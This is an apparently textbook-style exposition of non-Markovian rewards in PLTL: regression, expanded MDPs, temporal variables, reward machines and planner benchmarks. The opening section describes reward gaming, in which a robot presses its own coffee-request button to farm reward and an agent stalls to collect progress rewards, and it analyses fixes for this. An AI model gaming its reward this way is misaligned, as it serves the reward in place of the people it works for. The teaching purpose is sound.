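The formula d ∧ Y(¬d S c) works as intended if requests come from people who want coffee. But if people request coffee by pressing a button that the robot can also press, the robot can alternate between pressing the button and delivering a cup. If each requested cup earns a reward of 10, the discounted return is 9/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 47, even if nobody drinks the coffee. Adding a penalty of 1 for each step with an outstanding request, as in the previous section's list, reduces the return only to about 42.

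If the state records who pressed the button, the formula can be repaired with a proposition p that is true when the robot pressed it. The new formula, d ∧ Y(¬d S (c ∧ ¬p)), does not count the robot's own requests. But a robot might also cause requests indirectly, for example by spilling someone's coffee. If no proposition distinguishes a request that the robot provoked from any other, two histories that differ only in this way are the same sequence of sets of propositions, so every formula has the same truth value on both. Rewriting the formula cannot help then, and the designer needs another proposition or different reward values.

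One way to change the numbers is to charge the robot for each new request. The pair

(c ∧ (d ∨ ¬Y(¬d S c)) : −10)

takes away 10 when a request arrives and none was outstanding, or when one arrives at the same step as a delivery. On the seven-step history, the robot loses 10 at steps 1 and 5 and gets 10 back at steps 3 and 6. Pressing the button and delivering at the next step is now worth −10 + 9 = −1. Once somebody has asked, the charge is behind it, and the robot can only gain by delivering promptly.

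*ViStep-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents for visual tasks with many steps, contains a theorem about rewards that depend on a progress score before and after each step. A reward F is *loop-neutral* if its total is zero over any sequence of steps that ends at the score it started from. F is loop-neutral exactly when F(φ, ψ) = h(ψ) − h(φ) for some function h, where φ is the score before the step and ψ the score after it. If F has this form, its terms cancel over a loop. Conversely, suppose F is loop-neutral and let h(x) = F(0, x). The loop from 0 to x and back shows that F(x, 0) = −h(x). The loop from 0 to φ to ψ to 0 then gives h(φ) + F(φ, ψ) − h(ψ) = 0, which rearranges to the formula.

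Rewarding the score itself at every step is not loop-neutral, since an agent can collect rewards by standing still. In the paper's example, an agent gathers all the evidence for a question by the first step and then holds it until time runs out, without answering.

The coffee robot's score is 1 when no request is outstanding and 0 when one is. A reward of 10 for raising the score, with no penalty for lowering it, is not loop-neutral, so the robot can gain reward by going round the loop. A matching penalty fixes this, and the same remedy works for the tidy room. The pairs (d ∧ ¬Y d : 1) and (¬d ∧ Y d : −1) reward the robot for making the room tidy and penalize it when the room stops being tidy. Keeping it tidy is then worth 1, and alternating between tidy and untidy is worth 1/1.9 ≈ 0.53.

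Penalizing requests leaves the robot worse off after each request than if nobody had asked, so it would stay out of earshot if it could. Changing the reward and penalty values will not solve the problem as long as the formulas cannot distinguish the robot's own requests from other people's. If the reward for answering as fast as possible exceeds the penalty, the robot gains by causing requests; otherwise, it never gains from receiving one.

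A formula that rewards the absence of a fault can reward the wrong thing, because it also holds when the fault had no chance to occur. The pair (¬(¬d S c) : 1) gives a reward at every step where no request is outstanding, so a robot that nobody can find to make a request always gets the reward. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) describes such a case in FrozenLake, a standard test problem in which an agent crosses a grid to a goal while avoiding holes. The paper adds a rule that whenever the agent steps on a square called "act", it must later visit one called "reset". Two routes reach the goal in eight moves. One crosses "act" and then "reset", and the other never touches "act". Both satisfy the specification with certainty and give the same return, but the rule has an effect only on the first.

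To detect this, Bacchiani asks whether a successful run would still satisfy the specification if "reset" were impossible. If so, the rule made no difference in that run. Bacchiani also proves that removing the rule, retraining the agent and comparing the results can mislead. If some policy satisfies the full specification with certainty, that policy is also optimal for the weaker specification without the rule, at least when the agent earns a reward only for satisfying the specification at the end. Any difference between the two trained agents may then reflect only which of several equally good policies each happened to find.

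A designer who wants to see the rule exercised could reward the agent for each visit to "reset" that follows a visit to "act". An agent that can move between the two squares would then have a reason to keep going back and forth, just as the coffee robot has a reason to press the button.

### Rewards that overlap

Because the rewards for different formulas add up, an agent can earn more than anyone intended. Suppose one person writes (d ∧ Y(¬d S c) : 10) for the first delivery after a request, and a colleague, unaware of this, writes (d ∧ O₃ c : 10) for a delivery within three steps. On the seven-step history, the robot earns 20 at steps 3 and 6, and 10 at step 4 for an unwanted cup. Even if both people thought an errand worth 15 was more important than coffee, the robot would still favor the coffee, which earns 20. The combined formula from the previous section, d ∧ O₃ c ∧ Y(¬d S c), fixes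 this with a single reward of 10. A designer can set the reward for any other combination of conditions in the same way, but n overlapping conditions can have 2ⁿ combinations.

Some overlaps are intentional. Neufeld and colleagues use them to express exceptions. In one of their examples, the merchant may cut wood only when it has none. They subtract 100 from its reward whenever it cuts wood and add 100 whenever it cuts wood while carrying none, so the two amounts cancel when the cut is allowed. The trained merchant cut wood exactly once.

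This worked because the automata reset after each cut. Let x mean "the merchant cuts wood" and w mean "it is already carrying wood", and suppose the designer had used the persistent formulas (O x : −100) and (O(x ∧ ¬w) : 100). The first cut is legal and makes both formulas permanently true. Their rewards then sum to 0 at every later step, so the merchant can keep cutting wood without penalty. Without the O operators, the second cut earns −100, as it should. The single pair (x ∧ w : −100) has the same effect without any cancelling, so someone can later double the penalty without having to adjust a matching exception.

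## How does enlarging the state make the reward Markovian again?

A program can use PLTL reward formulas to work out what the state has to record, because a past-time formula splits into a condition on the present state and a condition on the history up to the previous step.

### Splitting a formula into now and one step ago

For S, the split is the identity

a S b ≡ b ∨ (a ∧ Y(a S b))

where ≡ means that both sides are true of the same histories. The step-by-step table for the coffee formula already relied on this rule. Putting ⊤ for a gives O b ≡ b ∨ Y O b. Bacchus and colleagues also use H a ≡ a ∧ Y H a, but this fails at step 0. There Y H a is false, so the right side is false even if a is true. The version that holds at every step is H a ≡ a ∧ ¬Y¬H a.

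Suppose the last state s of a history is known. One can then evaluate everything a formula φ requires of the present, and what remains is a condition on the history without s. Bacchus and colleagues call this condition the *regression* of φ through s and write it Regr(φ, s). For every history ⟨s₀, …, sₙ⟩ with n > 0 and sₙ = s,

⟨s₀, …, sₙ⟩ ⊨ φ if and only if ⟨s₀, …, sₙ₋₁⟩ ⊨ Regr(φ, s)

There is one clause for each kind of formula:

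- Regr(p, s) = ⊤ if the proposition p is in s, and ⊥ if not
- Regr(¬φ, s) = ¬Regr(φ, s)
- Regr(φ ∧ ψ, s) = Regr(φ, s) ∧ Regr(ψ, s)
- Regr(Y φ, s) = φ
- Regr(φ S ψ, s) = Regr(ψ, s) ∨ (Regr(φ, s) ∧ (φ S ψ))
- Regr(O φ, s) = Regr(φ, s) ∨ O φ
- Regr(H φ, s) = Regr(φ, s) ∧ H φ

The clause for S is the identity with the present part filled in. The clause for H is correct despite the exception at step 0 because regression applies only when there is an earlier step.

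Here are the results for the coffee formula and for the part of it under the Y, after simplifying expressions such as ⊤ ∧ φ to φ:

| Present state s | Regr(d ∧ Y(¬d S c), s) | Regr(¬d S c, s) |
|---|---|---|
| { } | ⊥ | ¬d S c |
| {c} | ⊥ | ⊤ |
| {d} | ¬d S c | ⊥ |
| {c, d} | ¬d S c | ⊤ |

In the seven-step history, the robot delivers at step 3, where the state is {d}. According to the third row, it earns a reward if ¬d S c was true at step 2. The state at step 2 is { }, so ¬d S c is true there only if it was true at step 1. The state at step 1 is {c} and the regression is ⊤, so the robot earns the reward whatever happened at step 0. The delivery of the unwanted cup at step 4 would earn a reward only if ¬d S c were true at step 3. The regression through {d} is ⊥, so no earlier history could have made that delivery earn a reward.

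Every entry in the table is ⊤, ⊥ or ¬d S c, so going further back never introduces another fact about the past.

### Building the expanded states

The algorithm in the 1996 paper generalizes this observation by producing *expanded states*, each consisting of an original state and a label. The label is a conjunction of PLTL formulas that are true of the history so far. It must determine which reward formulas are true now and, given the next state, what the next label will be.

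In its first phase, the algorithm gives each original state s a *label set* ls(s), a set of formulas that might matter there. A label for s goes through this set and asserts or denies each formula in it. The sets must be large enough for every label of s to determine

- the truth of every reward formula, and
- the truth of Regr(φ, s′), for every state s′ that can follow s and every formula φ in ls(s′).

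The second condition makes the label sets closed under regression. If φ may appear in the next label, the present label must already contain the information needed to determine whether it does.

The easiest choice is to put all subformulas of the reward formulas into every label set. This always works because regressing a subformula gives either another subformula or a combination of subformulas. Y φ regresses to φ, and φ S ψ regresses to a combination of φ S ψ with the regressions of φ and ψ. To keep the label sets smaller, the algorithm can start with the reward formulas alone. It then regresses each formula in ls(s′) through s′ and adds the result to the label set of every state that can precede s′, repeating until nothing new appears.

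The second phase builds the expanded MDP forward from the beginning of a run:

1. For each original state s, find the one label that is true of the history ⟨s⟩, which has no past. This gives the *start state* for s.
2. Take an expanded state (s, f) that has not yet been dealt with. For each state s′ that can follow s, find the label f′ for which f implies Regr(f′, s′). There is exactly one. Add (s′, f′) if it is new.
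3. Give the move from (s, f) to (s′, f′) the probability that the original process gives to the move from s to s′, for each action.
4. When no expanded states are left to deal with, set the reward of each one to the sum of the numbers whose formulas its label makes true.

The algorithm only creates labels that some run can reach, so it never has to prove that a label is consistent. An optional third phase uses a variant of the standard method for minimizing automata to merge expanded states whose differences don't affect rewards.

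### An example with twelve expanded states

Bacchus and colleagues illustrate the method with the reward formula q ∧ Y Y p, which is true if q holds now and p held two steps ago. Suppose that p and q are the only propositions, so there are four original states, and that any state can follow any other.

The economical version of the first phase begins with q ∧ Y Y p in every label set. Regressing this formula through a state gives Y p if q is true there and ⊥ otherwise, so the search adds Y p to every label set. Regressing Y p gives p, which it also adds, and regressing p gives ⊤ or ⊥, which ends the search. The present state already shows whether p is true, so a label only has to record whether q ∧ Y Y p and Y p are true.

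In the states { } and {p}, the formula q ∧ Y Y p is false, so each state has only two possible labels, Y p and ¬Y p. In {q} and {p, q}, both Y p and q ∧ Y Y p can be true or false, so each state has four. This gives 2 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 12 expanded states. If the label sets included all subformulas, each original state would have four labels, for 16 expanded states. The extra four would record whether p was true two steps ago in states without q. The reward doesn't depend on that information, because the formula is false without q and by the next step the value of p will be three steps old.

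The next table follows one run through the expanded MDP.

| Step | Original state | Label | Reward formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {p} | ¬Y p | false |
| 1 | {q} | Y p ∧ ¬Y Y p | false |
| 2 | {q} | ¬Y p ∧ Y Y p | **true** |
| 3 | {p, q} | ¬Y p ∧ ¬Y Y p | false |
| 4 | { } | Y p | false |
| 5 | {q} | ¬Y p ∧ Y Y p | **true** |

Steps 4 and 5 show why a state that can't earn a reward still needs a label. At step 5 the agent earns a reward if p was true at step 3. The original state { } at step 4 doesn't record this, but the label Y p does.

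Label sets can be smaller if some moves are impossible. Thiébaux and colleagues apply the same formula to a process with two actions that starts in { }. While p is false, action a makes p and q each true with independent probability 0.8. Action b makes q true with probability 0.8, but only while p and q are both false. Neither action has any other effect. An agent that reaches {p} is therefore stuck there and can never earn a reward, so regression adds nothing to the label set of {p}. The expanded MDP has eight states when it tracks all subformulas and six when it uses the smaller label sets.

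An ordinary planner can solve this MDP. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the values are:

| Expanded state | Value |
|---|---|
| { } | 6.2 |
| {p} | 0 |
| {q} | 7.1 |
| {p, q}, p just became true | 8.1 |
| {p, q}, p true for one step before | 9 |
| {p, q}, p true for two steps or more before | 10 |

The state {p, q} has three different values, so Bellman's equation could not handle the original process, where each state has only one. The best policy is to use b until q is true and then a until p is true. Trying a at once would save time but risks ending in {p}, and is worth about 5.9 at the start. The cautious policy is optimal only if the discount factor γ is above about 0.86, and below that it is better to try a at once. Thiébaux and colleagues call the cautious policy optimal without mentioning the discount factor.

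### Why an optimal policy carries over

To use the solution of the expanded MDP, one has to know that it also solves the original problem. Bacchus and colleagues define what an MDP must satisfy to count as an *expansion* of an NMRDP. There must be a function τ that removes the label from an expanded state, and a function σ that gives each original state its start state, such that:

1. τ(σ(s)) = s for every original state s.
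2. If action a leads from s to s′ with probability p > 0, then from every expanded version of s it leads with probability p to exactly one expanded version of s′.
3. If a run of the expanded MDP begins in a start state, the reward at each step equals the reward that the NMRDP assigns to the history one obtains by removing the labels.

The third condition covers only runs that begin in a start state because other expanded states imply earlier steps that the run doesn't include. If a run of the coffee robot began in { } with the label ¬d S c and the robot delivered at the next step, it would earn a reward even though the history { }, {d} contains no request. The start state for { } has the label ¬(¬d S c), so the same delivery earns no reward.

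Let π′ be a policy for the expanded MDP that chooses an action for each expanded state. It yields a history-dependent policy π for the NMRDP. After any history, π takes the action that π′ chooses in the last state of the matching run of expanded states. Each history has exactly one matching run from its start state, with the same probability (condition 2) and the same rewards (condition 3). The value of a policy is the average of the discounted rewards over all runs, weighted by probability, so V_π(s₀) = V_π′(σ(s₀)).

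This does not yet show that π is optimal if π′ is. A policy for the NMRDP may use the entire history, including details that the labels leave out, so one of these policies might do better than any policy based on labels. Let ρ be any policy for the NMRDP. An agent can also follow ρ in the expanded MDP by removing the labels from the run so far and applying ρ to the result. This policy, ρ′, has the same value as ρ because the runs match here too.

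But ρ′ is a policy for an ordinary MDP, and in an ordinary MDP remembering the past is no advantage. Whatever path led to a state, the same actions have the same prospects from there on, so an action that is best after one path is best after all of them. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018), in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, state the standard result: even if policies may depend on past states and actions, some optimal policy for an infinite process depends on the current state alone. If π′ is such an optimal policy, then

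V_ρ(s₀) = V_ρ′(σ(s₀)) ≤ V_π′(σ(s₀)) = V_π(s₀)

and no policy for the NMRDP is better than π.

The argument doesn't depend on PLTL and applies to any labelling of states that meets the three conditions. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* uses the same two maps to prove the corresponding theorem for monitors that compute numerical rewards. PLTL matters for finding the labels. Bacchus and colleagues prove that their algorithm always constructs an expansion if the rewards come from a list of PLTL formulas.

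### Adding variables instead of listing states

The 1996 algorithm lists every expanded state. That is a drawback when the designer has described the process by variables, since 30 yes-or-no variables already make about a billion states. In such a description, each action has a small decision tree for each variable, which gives the probability that the variable will be true at the next step. Some planners work directly on these trees without listing the states.

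For these planners, Bacchus and colleagues proposed a different construction in 1997. It leaves the description as it is and adds yes-or-no *temporal variables*, each of which tracks the truth of one past-time formula. The set T of added variables has to meet two conditions, where P is the set of ordinary propositions:

- T is *sufficient* for a reward formula φ if the present values of the variables in T and P determine whether φ is true now. In other words, φ ≡ b(T, P) for some boolean function b.
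- T is *dynamically closed* if the values of T and P at one step determine the value of every variable in T at the next step. In other words, for each t in T there is a boolean function b_t such that t ≡ Y b_t(T, P).

Sufficiency makes the reward Markovian, and dynamic closure does the same for the new variables.

Bacchus and colleagues build T by taking every subformula that begins with a temporal operator and putting a Y in front of it, unless it already begins with one. Without the added Ys, the set would be sufficient but would not meet the second condition. The variable for p S q, for example, can become true because q is true now, and the decision trees can use only the previous step. A formula that begins with Y depends only on earlier steps, and the identities for S and O let us recover the original subformulas.

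Their example is O(p S (q ∨ Y r)). It has three subformulas that begin with a temporal operator, which gives three variables:

- t₁ = Y O(p S (q ∨ Y r))
- t₂ = Y(p S (q ∨ Y r))
- t₃ = Y r

To express the reward formula through them, one splits it from the outside in:

- O(p S (q ∨ Y r)) ≡ (p S (q ∨ Y r)) ∨ t₁
- p S (q ∨ Y r) ≡ q ∨ t₃ ∨ (p ∧ t₂)

Together these give O(p S (q ∨ Y r)) ≡ q ∨ t₃ ∨ (p ∧ t₂) ∨ t₁, which contains no temporal operators apart from those inside the variables. The next values follow from the same lines. Each variable is a formula with a Y in front, so its next value is the present value of that formula:

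- next t₁ = q ∨ t₃ ∨ (p ∧ t₂) ∨ t₁
- next t₂ = q ∨ t₃ ∨ (p ∧ t₂)
- next t₃ = r

All three variables are false at step 0, as Y requires. Here they are over a run of six steps:

| Step | True at this step | t₁ | t₂ | t₃ | Reward formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | p | false | false | false | false |
| 1 | r | false | false | false | false |
| 2 | nothing | false | false | true | **true** |
| 3 | p | true | true | false | **true** |
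| 4 | nothing | true | true | false | **true** |
| 5 | p | true | false | false | **true** |

The next value of a temporal variable does not depend on the action or on chance, so its decision tree has only the probabilities 0 and 1 at its leaves. Bacchus and colleagues show that if the variables have the right values at step 0, each is true at exactly the steps where its formula is true of the history. For the coffee formula, the construction yields a single variable, Y(¬d S c), which is the same as the handmade bit m.

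The result is not always so economical. In the example with t₁, t₂ and t₃, t₂ is superfluous because t₁ is true whenever t₂ is. The reward formula itself is needlessly complicated: if p S x was true at some point, then x was true at some point, and vice versa, so O(p S x) is the same as O x. What remains, O(q ∨ Y r), means that q is true now or that q or r was true earlier. One variable would do for this, u = Y O(q ∨ r), with the reward formula q ∨ u and the next value q ∨ r ∨ u. The construction follows the formula as the designer wrote it and adds the same variables to every state, whereas the labels of 1996 can differ from state to state. Bacchus and colleagues do not claim that the number of variables is minimal, and rely on the planner to ignore those that turn out not to matter. (How much this costs in practice depends on the planner.)

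The construction also handles H incorrectly. For a reward such as (H ¬x : 2), it adds the variable Y H ¬x, whose correct value at step 0 is false. The 1997 paper then evaluates H ¬x as ¬x ∧ Y H ¬x, the identity that fails at step 0. H ¬x is therefore false at step 0, which makes the variable false at step 1, and both stay false at every later step. The agent never earns the reward, whatever it does. Rewriting H ¬x as ¬O x before starting fixes this, since the variable is then Y O x. Thiébaux and colleagues avoid the problem because they treat H as an abbreviation for ¬O¬.

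In the 1997 paper, PLTL formulas can also appear in the decision trees for actions. For example, a coffee machine might be more likely to fail if nobody has cleaned it since it last ran out of milk. The added variables then make the transitions Markovian, as they do the rewards.

### Keeping track while acting

The agent can follow the history-dependent policy π without writing it out as an infinite table, by running π′ and keeping track of its expanded state. It observes the original state s₀ and starts in the expanded state σ(s₀). At each step, it takes the action that π′ gives for its expanded state, observes the next original state, and moves to the only expanded version of that state that can follow. Thiébaux and colleagues' definition of equivalence requires this next expanded state to be the same for every action, so observing the states is enough.

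With temporal variables, the agent keeps track of the past by recomputing a few truth values at each step. It has to compute all the new values from the old ones before it replaces any. For example, the formula q ∧ Y Y p uses variables for Y p and Y Y p. The next value of Y p is the current value of p, and the next value of Y Y p is the current value of Y p. If a program overwrites Y p first and then copies it into Y Y p, both variables have the same value from then on, and the agent receives the reward when q holds and p held one step ago instead of two.

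Errors in the record can also come from outside, for instance from a faulty sensor. How long they last depends on the formula. If the coffee robot's record wrongly shows an outstanding request, the next delivery corrects it. But a variable such as Y O d can't become false once it is true, so if it is wrongly true, it stays wrong until the robot actually delivers.

The same bookkeeping also works in planners that search for a way to reach a goal rather than maximize reward. De Giacomo and colleagues use it to check a past-time goal at each point of the search.

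### The tracker as a reward machine

The record that the agent keeps has finitely many possible values, and its next value depends only on the present one and on what is true at the step. So the tracker is a deterministic finite automaton that also gives out rewards. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, made this kind of automaton the starting point for specifying rewards, without requiring that a formula lie behind it. Their *simple reward machine* consists of

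- a finite set U of machine states, with an initial state u₀,
- a set F of terminal states, which may be empty,
- a function δᵤ(u, σ) that gives the next machine state, where σ is the set of propositions true at the step,
- a function δᵣ(u, σ) that gives the reward, a number.

A general reward machine outputs a reward function at each machine state, rather than a number, and that function can depend on the original states and the action.

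The 1997 construction turns any list of PLTL reward formulas into a simple reward machine. Each combination of truth values for the temporal variables becomes a machine state, and the all-false combination becomes u₀. The next-value rules define δᵤ, and δᵣ is the sum of the rewards of the formulas that are true given u and σ. The coffee formula with a reward of 1 produces the two-state machine from the first section, with the states "idle" and "waiting".

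In the setting of Toro Icarte and colleagues, the machine receives its input after each action, from the step the agent has just taken, so it never reads the starting state. If somebody has already asked for coffee at step 0, the machine should therefore start in "waiting". Any reward due at step 0 has to be added separately.

To plan or learn with such a machine, one pairs each original state s with a machine state u. The pair ⟨s, u⟩ moves to ⟨s′, u′⟩ with the original probability of moving from s to s′ if u′ is the machine's next state, and with probability 0 otherwise. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that any policy for the resulting MDP earns the same expected return in the original problem with the machine running alongside. This is the equivalence of Bacchus and colleagues, with u as the label. *Do It for HER* likewise pairs the MDP with an automaton whose state holds the history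 needed to compute the rewards, but it builds the automaton from formulas with future operators.

The 1996 expansion attaches rewards to expanded states, while a simple reward machine attaches them to transitions between states. In automata theory, this is the difference between a Moore machine and a Mealy machine. Toro Icarte and colleagues use the same terms and note that a Mealy machine sometimes needs fewer states. This happens with the formula q ∧ Y Y p. If the agent's label records whether Y p is true, the agent can work out its next reward as soon as it sees the next state, because it earns the reward if q is true there and Y p was true before the move. It doesn't need to store Y Y p, so two labels for each original state suffice, which reduces the number of expanded states from twelve to eight.

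In an example from Toro Icarte and colleagues, an office robot earns 1 for bringing coffee to a certain room without stepping on any decorations. Their machine has an initial state, a state for "has coffee" and a terminal state. The machine moves to the terminal state when the robot steps on a decoration, with no reward, or when the robot delivers the coffee, with a reward of 1. The corresponding past-time formula is o ∧ Y O k ∧ H ¬x, where k means that the robot is at the coffee machine, o that it is in the room and x that it is on a decoration. This formula can be true at many steps, but the terminal state ends the episode at the first of them, so the robot can't collect the reward twice.

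Designers can also draw a reward machine directly, without starting from a formula. This lets them specify rewards that no PLTL formula can express, such as one that rewards d and then gives no reward for the next k steps. A machine with k + 1 states can give this reward. It starts in a "ready" state. If d is true there, the machine gives a reward and moves to the first of k countdown states. It then moves one state along at each step, giving no reward even if d is true, and is ready again after k steps. With k = 2, the coffee robot is rewarded for its deliveries at steps 3 and 6 of the seven-step history but not for the one at step 4, and a robot that keeps a room tidy at every step is rewarded at every third step.

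## How large does the enlarged problem get, and which construction is cheapest?

Each original state can appear in the expanded MDP once for every label, so the number of labels largely determines how hard the new problem is to solve. Bacchus and colleagues gave an upper bound in 1996. If the reward formulas have a total length of L symbols, they have at most L subformulas. Each label marks every subformula as true or false, so an original state has at most 2ᴸ labels.

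The bound is often far too high. The coffee formula d ∧ Y(¬d S c) has seven symbols, so the bound is 128 labels for each original state. If labels are made from all its subformulas, only two occur for each original state, because the state determines c and d, and the truth value of Y(¬d S c) then determines the rest. With c and d as the only propositions, there are four original states and so eight expanded states. Seven are enough, because the two copies of {c} can be merged: after {c}, a request is outstanding whatever happened before.

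### A reward that needs 2ⁿ labels

For some formulas, exponential growth is unavoidable. The 1996 paper's example is Yⁿ p, which is true if p held exactly n steps ago. Each of the last n values of p decides a reward, either now or at a later step, so the label has to record all n values, which have 2ⁿ possible combinations. For n = 20, a formula of 21 symbols produces over a million versions of every original state.

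No other construction can avoid this. Suppose p can be true or false at any step, and take two histories that end in the same original state but differ in whether p was true j steps ago, where j is between 1 and n. If a construction gave both histories the same expanded state, they would still share one after continuing through the same n − j original states, because each expanded state has only one successor for a given next original state. By then the difference in p is n steps old, so one history earns the reward and the other does not. But an expanded state has only one reward, so the two histories needed different labels from the start. A reward machine needs only half as many labels, 2ⁿ⁻¹, because it attaches rewards to transitions and so doesn't have to store the value of p that decides the present reward.

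Contrary to what Bacchus and colleagues say, an agent doesn't need all these distinctions to follow an optimal policy for Yⁿ p. In a process that never ends, the pair (Yⁿ p : r) gives the same rewards as (p : r), only n steps later, so in every run its return equals that of (p : γⁿr). With n = 10 and γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 becomes a reward of 3.49 without the delay, and the state doesn't have to record any history. Their claim does hold for d ∧ Yⁿ c, which rewards coffee delivered exactly n steps after a request, if deliveries take effort. The robot then has to remember which of the recent steps brought a request, or it won't know when to deliver.

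### Quick labels, small labels and variables

Labels made from all subformulas take almost no preparation, since the program only has to list the subformulas, but a deadline can produce far more labels than necessary. In the formula d ∧ O_k c, the part O_k c abbreviates the disjunction of Y c, Y² c and so on up to Yᵏ c. Each of these is a subformula, so the labels record separately whether there was a request at each of the previous k steps, which makes 2ᵏ labels. Deciding the reward only requires knowing how long ago the latest request was, which has k + 1 possible values. For a deadline of ten steps, the construction makes 1,024 labels where 11 would be enough.

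The optional last phase of the 1996 algorithm can merge the redundant states in time polynomial in the size of the expanded MDP, but the algorithm first has to build that MDP with all 1,024 labels.

Regression avoids building unneeded states. For a deadline of ten steps, regressing one step gives the condition "a request now or in the previous nine steps". Each further step shortens the deadline by one, so only about ten conditions arise. Bacchus and colleagues state that the resulting MDP has the smallest possible number of states.

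Finding the conditions can take a lot of computation, however. In the worst case the search takes exponentially many rounds, and the label sets grow doubly exponentially, because m subformulas can combine into 2^(2ᵐ) logically different conditions. That is 256 for three subformulas and over four billion for five. The program also has to recognize when two conditions are equivalent, or the search may never end. Bacchus and colleagues recommend starting with regression and using subformulas instead for any reward formula that causes trouble.

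For deadlines, the designer can get the small MDP from the simple method by rewriting the formula. O₃ c is equivalent to Y(c ∨ Y(c ∨ Y c)). The subformulas that begin with Y mean "a request in the previous step", "in the previous two steps" and "in the previous three steps". Each implies the next, so only four combinations of truth values are possible instead of eight. A ten-step deadline gives 11 combinations, which is the minimum.

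The temporal variables of 1997 are quick to add, and the number of possible states matters less with them because the planner never lists the states. It works instead with decision trees or with *decision diagrams*, which are decision trees that store identical branches only once. If the value of a state depends on 3 of 30 variables, the diagram needs a handful of nodes, while a table would need about a billion entries.

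A planner of this kind can also ignore history that turns out not to matter. In an example from Bacchus and colleagues, an agent earns a reward for delivering an item within five steps of an order, but in bad weather the delivery is too risky. The 1996 algorithm must record the order in every state from which some policy could earn the reward. The later planner computes action values as it goes, so its diagram omits the time of the order where the best policy is to stay at home.

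### Eight, six or seven states

On the small process from the previous section, where the agent earns a reward for q ∧ Y Y p and gets stuck if it reaches {p}, labels made from all subformulas gave eight expanded states and regression labels gave six. Thiébaux and colleagues' own method, which describes rewards with future operators, gives seven.

The three results differ only in the dead end, {p}. Tracking all subformulas gives {p} three versions, depending on whether p was false one step ago, true one step ago but false two steps ago, or true at both. Regression gives it one version, since no reward can follow. The future-operator method gives it two, because it creates expanded states one step at a time while the planner is searching. It therefore keeps track of a reward that is due if q becomes true, without checking whether q can become true. Thiébaux and colleagues call the result *blind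 minimal*, meaning that it is the smallest MDP a program can build without looking ahead.

### The first implementation

Neither the 1996 paper nor the 1997 paper reports an implementation. Thiébaux and colleagues published the first one, NMRDPP (Non-Markovian Reward Decision Process Planner), which includes all the constructions above and several methods for solving the resulting MDPs. In their introductory example, an agent can flip or tilt a coin. It receives a reward of 5 for the first head and 1 each time the sequence heads, heads, tails occurs. The two original states become six with regression labels, and the version with temporal variables solved the problem in 1.22 seconds.

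Thiébaux and colleagues ran their main experiments on four artificial domains, two of which they wrote themselves, and on others they generated at random. In one of their own domains, each action switches a single proposition on or off, and in the other, every action can lead to any state. The remaining two, a best case and a worst case, came from earlier work on decision diagrams. The search methods were given no hints about the domains, so the results probably understate how well methods that can use hints, including the researchers' own, perform in practice.

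They ruled out labels made from all subformulas, which were often ten times slower than regression labels. Building the expanded MDP took most of the time, so merging states afterwards helped little. The time-consuming search for smaller label sets was therefore worthwhile in all but "pathological" cases.

The type of reward affected which method performed best much more than the probabilities in the domain did, which had little effect. The next table gives the results for four rewards over propositions p₁ to pₙ, with n up to 12. "Reachability check" means that the program first works out which combinations of variables can occur from the starting state.

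| Reward | Smallest expanded MDP, relative to the original | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First time that all are true | Constant factor | Temporal variables with reachability check | Regression labels |
| All true one after another, from the start | Factor proportional to n | Future operators | Temporal variables |
| Some pᵢ, then pᵢ₊₁ at the next step | Factor of at most 2 | Temporal variables | Future operators |
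| All true n steps ago | Factor of 2ⁿ | Temporal variables | Regression labels |

(For the third reward, Thiébaux and colleagues give a factor that grows with n. Two labels are enough, because the next reward depends only on the present state and the next one, so a label only has to show whether the present step earns a reward.)

In the first row, methods that list states did badly even though the expanded MDP is small. Temporal variables were nearly always fastest until they ran out of memory for larger n in the last row. The designer could again move that row's reward n steps earlier and discount it. In the second row, the past-time methods did badly because they split a long sequence into separate subformulas, so the program has to work out the order of events again.

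### Syntax and the minimality claim

How the designer writes a formula also strongly affected the running time. Thiébaux and colleagues compared Yⁿ(p₁ ∧ … ∧ pₙ) with Yⁿ p₁ ∧ … ∧ Yⁿ pₙ, which means the same but has n times as many temporal subformulas. For n = 5, the first needs 5 temporal variables and the second 25. The longer version took more time with every method, so they advise keeping formulas as short as possible. But the two ways of writing a deadline show that length isn't everything, because subformula labels depend on how many combinations of truth values can occur.

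Their most serious criticism concerns lists of several rewards. Suppose the agent earns the same reward r for each proposition that was true one step ago, so the list is (Y p₁ : r), …, (Y pₙ : r). The total reward depends only on how many propositions were true, but regression labels also record which ones, because the 1996 algorithm requires each label to determine the truth of every reward formula separately. The resulting MDP is therefore larger than necessary, contrary to the earlier claim.

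In the domain where each action switches one proposition, the previous state either was the same as the present one or differed from it in one proposition. Regression gives each of these n + 1 possibilities its own label. But three labels are enough, because the number of true propositions can only have been one lower, the same or one higher. This agrees with the measurements, in which the MDP grew in proportion to n with regression labels and stayed within three times its original size with future operators.

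Thiébaux and colleagues report the same pattern for the domain where every action can lead to any state, but it can't be right there. The previous state could have had anywhere from 0 to n true propositions, so the current step has n + 1 possible rewards, and every construction that attaches rewards to states needs at least n + 1 labels.

The designer can restore minimality by writing one formula for each possible total, but this list is exponentially long. Merging states at the end would also work, though it requires building the larger MDP first.

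### History that turns out not to matter

Thiébaux and colleagues also tested the 1997 conjecture that a planner can discard irrelevant history while searching for a policy. They used the formula g ∧ Yⁿ c to reward achieving a goal g exactly n steps after a trigger c, and added a second reward for keeping either g or c false. Once the second reward was large enough, the best policy no longer pursued the first.

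With temporal variables, the running time dropped sharply at that point if the second reward was for avoiding the goal, but not if it was for avoiding the trigger. With future operators, the reverse happened. With regression labels, the running time did not drop in either case, because the program computes the labels before it has any information about the best policy. The conjecture was therefore half right for this type of reward. Thiébaux and colleagues recommend temporal variables when the goal is unlikely or costly to reach, and future operators when the trigger is.

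The next problem was more realistic, based on a standard test for planners in which an elevator takes passengers to their floors. In the simple version, the agent earned 50 the first time each passenger reached their destination. Temporal variables were fastest for small buildings but soon ran out of memory, and the future-operator method eventually became the fastest. Regression produced no fewer states here than labels from all subformulas. Both methods gave different labels to states in which the same passengers had arrived, depending on who had arrived last.

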